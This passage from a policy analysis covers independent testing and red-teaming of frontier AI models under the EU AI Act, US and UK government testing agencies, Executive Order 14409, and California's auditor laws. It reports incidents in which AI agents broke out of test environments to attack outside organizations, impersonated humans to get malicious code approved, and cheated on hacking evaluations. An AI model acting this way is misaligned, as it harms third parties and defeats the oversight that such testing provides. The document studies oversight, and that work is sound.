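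A company that only lets testers query its model and one that lets them examine the model's internals can therefore both call their access appropriate. The definition of "best practice" makes this worse, because it refers to the methods that developers of these models accept among themselves as best. If all the large companies give testers one week of access through a chat window, they can claim to be following best practice.

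There is also a good case for flexibility. The Code's recitals say that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, and a minor update does not need the same examination as a model with new hacking capabilities. Goyal and colleagues found that the best kind of access depends on the question. Deeper access also brings greater security risks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office has to review the Code only every two years, so a detailed list could be out of date for much of the time between reviews.

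These arguments are strong for access to a model's internals but weaker for testing time and the version without safeguards, since almost any serious test of dangerous abilities needs the last two. The AI Office could set minimums for those two and leave the rest open. It could do this by issuing guidance on the Code's concepts rather than updating the text, which signatories would have to sign again.

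### Who signed, and what a signature changes

About 26 companies initially signed the Code of Practice, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

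Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Code does go beyond Article 55 by requiring outside testers, which the article does not mention. Meta must still comply with Article 55, but it has to show that its testing is good enough without relying on the Code, which the Commission has already accepted as adequate.

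The main reason to sign the Code is that, as CSET explains, regulators will assume that a company following it complies with the Act. The Code itself, however, states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, so officials will check whether they honour their commitment to use outside evaluators. A signatory can withdraw at any time, though doing so just before a potentially embarrassing test would attract attention.

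A recent amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not weaken these duties. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Before the amendment was adopted, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that this delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

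### What the AI Office can do

The Commission has four main powers over these developers, and it can use them in order of severity.

Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand the documents that a developer must keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. The Commission must give its reasons, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines.

*Article 92* of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the EU's member states. It can do so to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint experts who are independent of AI developers to do the testing, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. Of the arrangements described so far, this comes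 closest to mandatory red teaming by testers the company doesn't choose.

*Article 93* of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers improvements, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. The Commission can also request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and legal representatives, but the article doesn't mention Article 55, which covers adversarial testing. A developer that had done no such testing could therefore dispute an instruction to start. The Commission would have to evaluate the model first, restrict its sale, or impose a fine.

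Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €50 billion in sales would risk a fine of up to €1.5 billion. The Commission can also fine a company for giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Without that rule, a company might choose to withhold damaging information.

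Members of the public cannot use the Act's general complaints tool to report a breach of Article 55. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes separate channels for whistleblowers with a professional connection to a developer and for businesses that build products on its model. An uninvited red team belongs to neither group, so it can publish its findings or write to the AI Office, but it cannot file a formal complaint that the office must register.

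### The first four months

The AI Office began by sending developers formal requests for information in August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the office, gives the date as August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as August 29. One set of requests, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Another concerned safety, including how developers use independent external evaluators and monitor models after release. Virkkunen said in November that the largest companies had replied and that the office was analyzing their answers. The Commission has not published the answers, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many developers claimed an exception.

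Accidents soon overtook this routine inquiry. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models attacked three organizations during security tests. On September 11, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could recall a model. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which affected the EU, and what they had changed since. Virkkunen admitted that her officials had learned of some cases from the press. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the two companies' replies arrived on November 24.

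By September 10, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Cornelißen reports. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A spokesperson said in December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies, so ENISA presumably got access by agreement rather than under Article 92.

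The Commission has few people to test frontier models. In July it introduced an enforcement team of 38, according to McNeil (2026) in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. The research group Pour Demain had recommended at least 160 staff for supervising these models by 2030. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts assists the Commission, and the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate serves as lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

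In November, Pour Demain and two other groups told EU leaders in a letter that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The criticism is fair, because the AI Office can read that a model passed an outside test but cannot rerun many such tests with 38 people.

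### Models that escape before release

Both companies' incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research activities. Some legal experts therefore argue that the Act does not apply to a model until it is on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

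That reading helps the Commission but is a little strange, because a developer would come under the law only after its precautions had failed. A better argument for the Commission is that Article 55 also covers risks arising from a model's development. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

Even if the Commission wins this argument, the Code would still bring in external evaluators too late. It requires the full assessment, with external evaluators, before a model goes on the market. Earlier in development, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations that can be entirely automated and need not meet the Code's main testing standards. A company can therefore run a powerful new model in a hacking test before any independent evaluator has seen it.

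Outside testers can also create security risks. Anthropic's models reached the internet because of a faulty configuration at its testing partner, Irregular, which was also one of the firms that tested Astra for OpenAI. A rule that brought evaluators in earlier would also have to cover the security of their test environments.

The Commission may soon have to defend its reading of the Act. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January.

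## Testing by government agencies in the United States and Britain

Government testers in the United States and Britain have to ask for access to a model, whereas the European Commission can demand it. The American testing body is a small office within NIST. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In fall 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." The British body is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

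### Access by agreement

CAISI gets its access through voluntary agreements with developers. It announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed in 2024, renegotiated theirs to fit the administration's AI action plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

The agreements cover testing both before and after a model's release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can be done on classified systems. The announcement describes the expected result as "voluntary product improvements," so the developer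 decides how to respond to a bad finding.

CAISI's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, limits the center's safety work to "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The listed risks do not include chatbots giving diet plans to 13-year-olds. Under the same page, the center must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is an odd duty for a body that is supposed to judge that technology impartially.

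UK AISI also relies on voluntary agreements, but its budget is roughly eight times CAISI's $10 million a year, and it studies a wider range of subjects. Besides weapons and hacking, it has studied whether chatbots flatter users, misinform voters or acknowledge being AI. Microsoft signed agreements with both agencies in May. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* compares the adversarial testing the company plans with CAISI to checking airbags and brakes.

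The best evidence that this kind of access leads to repairs comes from ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI combined ordinary software flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent. Under certain conditions, this let an attacker control the agent's session remotely and impersonate the user. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI repeatedly attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in the same product and in GPT-5. The testers were given versions that would help with any request, and they could read the written reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor. They found more than a dozen weaknesses, which led to further fixes. OpenAI presents this work as a benefit of voluntary cooperation, and in this case it was. But OpenAI wanted the flaws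 fixed, so the example doesn't show what happens when a developer disagrees with the testers or is about to launch.

### A joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026 the two agencies tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model's weights by July 27, eleven days after its release. The timing mattered because a company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

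One test used a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones." To complete it, a model must carry out a 32-step attack across four sections of the network. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts. The evaluators had given it initial access to the network, which was deliberately vulnerable and had no one defending it. The agencies therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 1 percent or as high as 40 percent.

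The other test, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks in which a model tries to exploit software flaws. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target machine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the leading American models did in 20 tasks. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* (2026) gives Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2 percent, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. Since Kimi K3 completed no full exploit, its score must reflect partial progress.

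The test gave defenders an early idea of what the model could do, and the comparison with American models is useful. But neither agency had set a score at which the weights should stay private, and neither could have stopped Moonshot from releasing them, which it did as planned.

### What the agencies publish

In 2024 the two agencies published the results of joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Their publishing practices have since diverged. UK AISI regularly publishes unflattering results about named American models. In September 2026 it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

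Another British test, from July, measured how often five OpenAI and Anthropic models cheated on hacking challenges. A model had to find a hidden string of text by a permitted route, but some searched the internet for the answer or attacked the system running the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 percent), and Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8 percent. The institute called these figures lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed cases. A government report like this helps other testers, who may otherwise mistake cheating for skill.

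CAISI's recent public assessments of particular models, as listed by NIST, cover DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, all Chinese. Americans who want a recent government assessment of a model from OpenAI or Anthropic will mostly have to rely on British ones. In August, Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain systems performed, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center has, however, published draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, and is taking comments on it until February 22, 2027.

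### How Executive Order 14409 works

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The White House had been considering rules for testing such models before release, and an early draft would have made the tests mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, created a voluntary system instead.

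*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects classified systems, decides whether a model qualifies. The director must consult officials including the national cyber director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but does not need their consent.

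A developer that has trained a model unusually good at hacking can ask the government whether the model is covered. If the NSA director decides that it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners," whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure, such as power or banking systems. The developer can then release the model to everyone whenever it likes.

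Under the order, the 30 days run back from a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe the window as 30 days before public release. The partners may get the model much earlier than the public. If they get it six weeks earlier, the government could first see it about ten weeks before the public does. Previous drafts had allowed 90 days. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI, called the reduction "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying a launch, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

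Crossing the benchmark's threshold makes a model eligible for a review, but the order does not specify what would count as a bad result or what officials should do about one. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would fall below the threshold, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

### How voluntary the order is

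Section 3 of the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" based on it. Breaking Defense (2026) nevertheless argued that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, because the agency must maintain its benchmark whether or not they cooperate. The NSA must indeed maintain the benchmark, and it could presumably run it on any model it can buy access to. But nothing in the section allows the agency to demand unreleased models from companies, which are the models the system is meant to cover.

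The law firm Ropes & Gray argues in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies could come to feel they must accept review windows and lists of trusted partners. A developer that sells to the government would have an obvious reason to take part. Tucker reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (August 2026) that technology companies were offering safety ideas to keep their federal contracts.

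Officials also gain influence by selecting the trusted partners. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role against companies in conflict with the administration. Such a conflict had already arisen in March, when the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its rules on autonomous weapons.

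Sacks said the order was meant only for models that represent a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, not for every new version. That would be a sensible limit, given how few people can do this testing. But the threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether the NSA is applying it that way.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until August 1 to design the framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On August 3 a White House official confirmed that it was final and that companies would discuss it at a meeting the next day, but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) noted that the administration had not disclosed the document, the test metrics or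 the starting date. The framework was still secret more than a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Like private testers, the government has good reason to keep its test questions from developers, and some questions may also reveal weaknesses in real systems. But neither concern justifies hiding the procedure, because publishing how long a review takes, who receives the findings and how officials respond to alarming results would not help a hacker.

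Since then the White House has put more emphasis on companies' own arrangements. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the September accord with six companies appears to move in the opposite direction from the June order, toward self-policing. In October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks within 120 days.

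On December 3 the White House announced deadlines for the accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company has agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee. The promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will hire the auditors themselves, which brings back the conflicts of interest that a government tester was supposed to avoid.

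### Independence from companies and from politicians

Government testers have two advantages over the private evaluators that companies invite. Staff with security clearances can use classified information about how hostile states attack computer networks, which most private evaluators never see. Taxpayers fund their work, so they do not risk losing a company's business by writing a harsh report.

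Voluntary access weakens the second advantage, because UK AISI does not need the companies' money but does need their models and, apparently, the US government's goodwill. In September 2026, reports emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until a US review was complete. UK AISI said in a letter that month that, according to Anthropic, no organization outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. By October the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

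CAISI has been vulnerable to domestic politics. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, gave up Anthropic shares to become its director in April and lost the job after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his links to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST now runs the center as acting director. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Two former government officials later told the Associated Press that the center's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could soften findings to please the industry. Others expect the center to gain influence and perhaps money. Both could happen, but without published reports, outsiders could not tell whether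 officials had softened the findings.

Government testers can also lose control of the models they test. In August, UK AISI disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had acted against real people and organizations during a hacking test. According to The Indian Express, one agent created fake online identities and posed as a human to get approval for running malicious code on a live website. The attempt failed. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that most testing could resume by October 1. AISI disclosed the failure within weeks and explained what it had changed, whereas less is publicly known about CAISI's safeguards.

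Neither agency can order a company to act on its findings. Britain's AISI states in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to mandate requirements for developers. Some members of Congress want to make federal review compulsory.

### A second opinion for the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. A badly designed threshold could let a dangerous model escape review, and no qualified outsider could notice. The order requires the director to consult other officials, but they all belong to the same administration.

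The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes having federally funded research centers assess models. These centers are nonprofit laboratories that work for government agencies under long-term agreements, and the proposed candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Federal approval of cloud-computing services already works in a similar way. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA.

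The research centers could catch technical mistakes, but they would be less independent than the proposal suggests. They hold contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and might hesitate to embarrass their sponsor. The federation concedes that another assessor would take time and resources, and a review of at most 30 days leaves little time to spare. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners is easier to defend because it would take little effort, reveal no test questions and make favoritism harder to hide.

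### The call for international control

On September 21, 2026, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models." Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders supported it at launch, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. The call remained open to other leaders.

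The statement calls for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. It also calls on governments to share reports of serious incidents and to give every region access to trusted evaluation. It recommends that UN member states explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

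None of this is binding. The statement does not define the thresholds or create the institution, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at the launch. In November a further joint declaration, published as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) and *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), described the risks of frontier models as global and beyond any single state or company's ability to manage. Several countries can already develop good tests, and Singapore has its own AI safety institute, but they would need the developer's permission to run those tests on an unreleased American model. Britain's experience in September suggests that they might also need the White House's permission.

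## California's rules for AI auditors

California has passed more AI laws than any other state, and three of them deal with outside examination of AI models. As of early December 2026, a developer there can still release a frontier model without letting an outsider test it. One law makes large developers disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, and the other two regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire them. In November, state officials proposed making independent testing compulsory.

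### What SB 53 makes developers disclose

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and build a "kill switch" for emergencies. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as a compromise that requires transparency and gives the state little control. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for lawmakers, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), called SB 53's approach "very light-touch."

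SB 53's main duties fall on developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework that describes their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single event that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing it.

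A company could satisfy both rules by stating that it used no outside evaluators. If it does use them, the law lets it choose who they are and how much access and time they get. It could probably leave out how long they had, even if they had only four days, as SecureBio did with GPT-6 Astra.

SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so a developer that promises outside testing before every release and then skips it breaks the law. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty. The White House commitments of 2023 had no comparable enforcement. But the risk of a penalty also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer phrases such as "may consider," which Stelling and colleagues found throughout the existing frameworks.

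*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on putting SB 53 into practice, explains the reasoning behind the law. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules, and those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore trusts companies to design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and relies on government bodies to verify what they claim. The report calls the law a first step and says California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem." That is a polite way of saying that the state has the trust and not yet much of the verification. (One of the report's 13 authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now works for Anthropic, and one of its advisers for OpenAI.)

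### AB 1405 and the register of auditors

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws meant to create a supply of AI auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that the state cannot expect industry "to simply grade its own homework." Neither law requires any company to undergo an audit, so the headline is misleading. Illinois requires an annual audit, but California has so far only regulated the auditing profession.

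AB 1405 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must pay an annual fee and show their registration number in advertisements, and anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website. Auditors must also list the California laws they audit against, describe their procedures, and keep audit reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to a law-firm analysis on Mondaq.

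The law also requires auditors to be independent. An auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not evaluate its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for the matter under audit. These rules address some of the conflicts of interest that private evaluators face, but lawmakers loosened them before the final version. An earlier version barred auditors from accepting a job with the audited company for 12 months after finishing the audit, while the final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in it. An auditor could apparently give a company a favorable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

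Each audit report must give the audit's scope, objectives and limits, the results with supporting documents, and the remedies for any deficiencies. It must also state whether the company followed its internal safety standards. The auditor must sign and date a statement that the audit followed AB 1405, but this doesn't certify that the model is safe. The report goes to the audited company, and the bill's digest includes no duty to publish it or send it to the state.

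If the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants in good standing are exempt from some of the reporting and independence requirements, because they already answer to the California Board of Accountancy. That makes it easier for accounting firms to enter the market. These firms know a great deal about checking a company's procedures, but most know much less about testing whether a chatbot can be made to give dangerous information, such as an explanation of nerve agents.

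### SB 813 and designated verifiers

SB 813 adds an optional second tier. An auditor can ask the Government Operations Agency to designate it as an independent verification organization (IVO) by showing expertise in assessing the risks of AI models and in choosing assessment methods. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, called it a "voluntary flexible framework."

Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency should look for IVOs with qualified staff and no operational or management dependence on the companies they assess. A company may pay its IVO at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the company can still hire a more lenient IVO the next year.

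The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Possible grounds include false statements in an audit report, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. IVOs must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on changes to their funding, but they do not have to disclose what they found in any model. SB 813 also does not give them a right to examine models, so their access depends on what the company agrees to.

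The law offers companies a possible advantage in court. Suppose a chatbot helps a man poison several people and their families sue the developer. If a designated private body had certified the model, the first version of SB 813 would have created a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The court would have assumed that the developer had been careful, and the families would have had to prove otherwise. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) described this protection more loosely as "civil immunity."

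Lawmakers dropped that presumption. In the final law, an audit performed under a standard identified by the agency is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," such a lawsuit. The developer can present its audit, the families can challenge it, and the court decides how much weight to give it. The lawyers writing on Mondaq say the exact meaning is unclear but think courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

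The change was an improvement, because a certificate from a body the developer pays should not shift the burden of proof onto injured people. But the clause mentions only that an audit took place, not its outcome, so a developer could cite an audit that found serious faults. If the families obtained the report, they could point to every fault the developer had left unrepaired. This risk would lead cautious developers to fix what the auditor found, and cynical ones to define the audit so narrowly that it found little.

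No audit can provide even this modest benefit until the agency has identified some standards. Earlier drafts would have created a state commission and required the state to develop minimum and advanced safety standards. Lawmakers removed both provisions on August 24. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed the change but still argued that a state framework for IVOs was premature. The agency will instead draw on existing standards and consult working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology best, but their employers will benefit if the standards are easy to meet.

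### Would a red-team exercise count as an audit?

Both laws define a covered AI audit as one "conducted to assess internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company has implemented for an AI model and that are necessary to comply with state law. An AI auditor is someone who conducts such an audit on behalf of a third party. SB 813 does not separately define "audit".

Suppose again that a red team tries to get a chatbot to help with a nerve agent. The team is studying the model's answers, but the definition of a covered audit concerns the company's controls. If the company only wants to know what its chatbot will reveal, the exercise probably doesn't qualify.

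The answer is less clear if the company has a filter that blocks questions about chemical weapons and has promised in its safety framework to keep the filter working. The filter is arguably a "system" implemented for the model. Because SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework, the filter is also arguably necessary for compliance with state law. If a team is hired to establish whether the filter works as promised, that purpose may therefore make its work a covered audit, even though the work itself is the same as before.

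The usual red-team report would still fall short of AB 1405's requirements. It covers the results, for example by listing four successful attacks with transcripts, but it normally doesn't cover whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and it lacks the signed statement. A registered auditor could assess compliance and sign the statement, drawing on the red team's findings. This is the most sensible way to fit red teaming into these laws.

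An earlier draft of SB 813 from 2026, described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also counted an assessment of a model "in accordance with an advanced safety standard." If the state had written such a standard for adversarial testing, a red-team exercise could have qualified on its own. The final definition omits this option.

Most independent red teamers would therefore not have to register:

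- **Uninvited testers.** The Center for Countering Digital Hate chose its own questions about ChatGPT and published its own conclusions. It was not auditing compliance on behalf of anyone.
- **Participants in public exercises.** The people who queued for laptops at DEF CON were looking for failures in models, and nobody engaged them to examine a company's controls.
- **Contractors who look for dangerous abilities or unknown flaws.** They probably do not need to register, provided that they do not sell the work as a check on legal compliance.
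- **Firms that offer to test whether safeguards satisfy SB 53.** They should expect to register, because the ban covers offering and selling covered audits as well as conducting them.

Regulations adopted by the agency under AB 1405 could change this reading. An explicit exemption for research and ordinary red teaming would help, because a small group with no lawyer may otherwise avoid useful work. The first version of AB 1405 defined an AI auditor as anyone who "assesses an AI system or model on behalf of a third party," according to an April 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That definition would have included nearly every hired red team, but even in that version "covered audit" meant only an audit that a state law required.

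It is also uncertain whether a specialist group such as SecureBio could become an IVO. SB 813 defines an IVO as an AI auditor, and an AI auditor as one that conducts covered audits. But under another clause, an IVO does not have to conduct audits of legal compliance to register. This suggests that lawmakers wanted to leave room for groups that test models for danger. It would be better for the agency to read the law that way, because otherwise the state could designate experts in legal compliance to assess the risk of biological weapons.

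### The governor's order and the November proposals

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). By then, AI agents' attacks on outside companies, including Hugging Face, had alarmed the public. The order brought forward the agency's deadlines for writing the IVO criteria and opening the registry. It also directed the agency to consult national experts and advise by November 16 on four possible changes to the law: placing IVOs inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers, having the developers' safety documents independently verified, requiring a kill switch, and adding loss-of-control incidents to those that companies must report. Two of these ideas, outside examination and the kill switch, resemble parts of the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

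The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. Four outside experts advised on it: Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Rob Reich of Stanford University; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; and Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer. The report goes well beyond the existing laws, as the table shows.

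| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers disclose the involvement of outside evaluators (SB 53) | Law, in force | Since January 2026 |
| The state publishes criteria for IVOs (SB 813) | Law, criteria not yet published | May 1, 2027, under the order; the law allows until January 1, 2028 |
| The state opens a registry of auditors (AB 1405) | Law, registry not yet open | December 1, 2027, under the order; the law allows until January 1, 2029 |
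| Only registered auditors may conduct covered audits (AB 1405) | Law, not yet in force | January 1, 2029 |
| Large developers must undergo independent testing by licensed IVOs | Proposal | None |
| State officials assign evaluations to auditors | Proposal, for the state to consider | None |
| The state can order an emergency shutdown of a model | Proposal | None |

Under the proposals, the state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency. Independent testing would cover all stages of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A rule limited to public releases would miss incidents like the Hugging Face attack. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test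 procedures, get sufficient access to the models, and give regulators unredacted findings. Companies could no longer withhold damaging results from regulators, although the public might still not see them.

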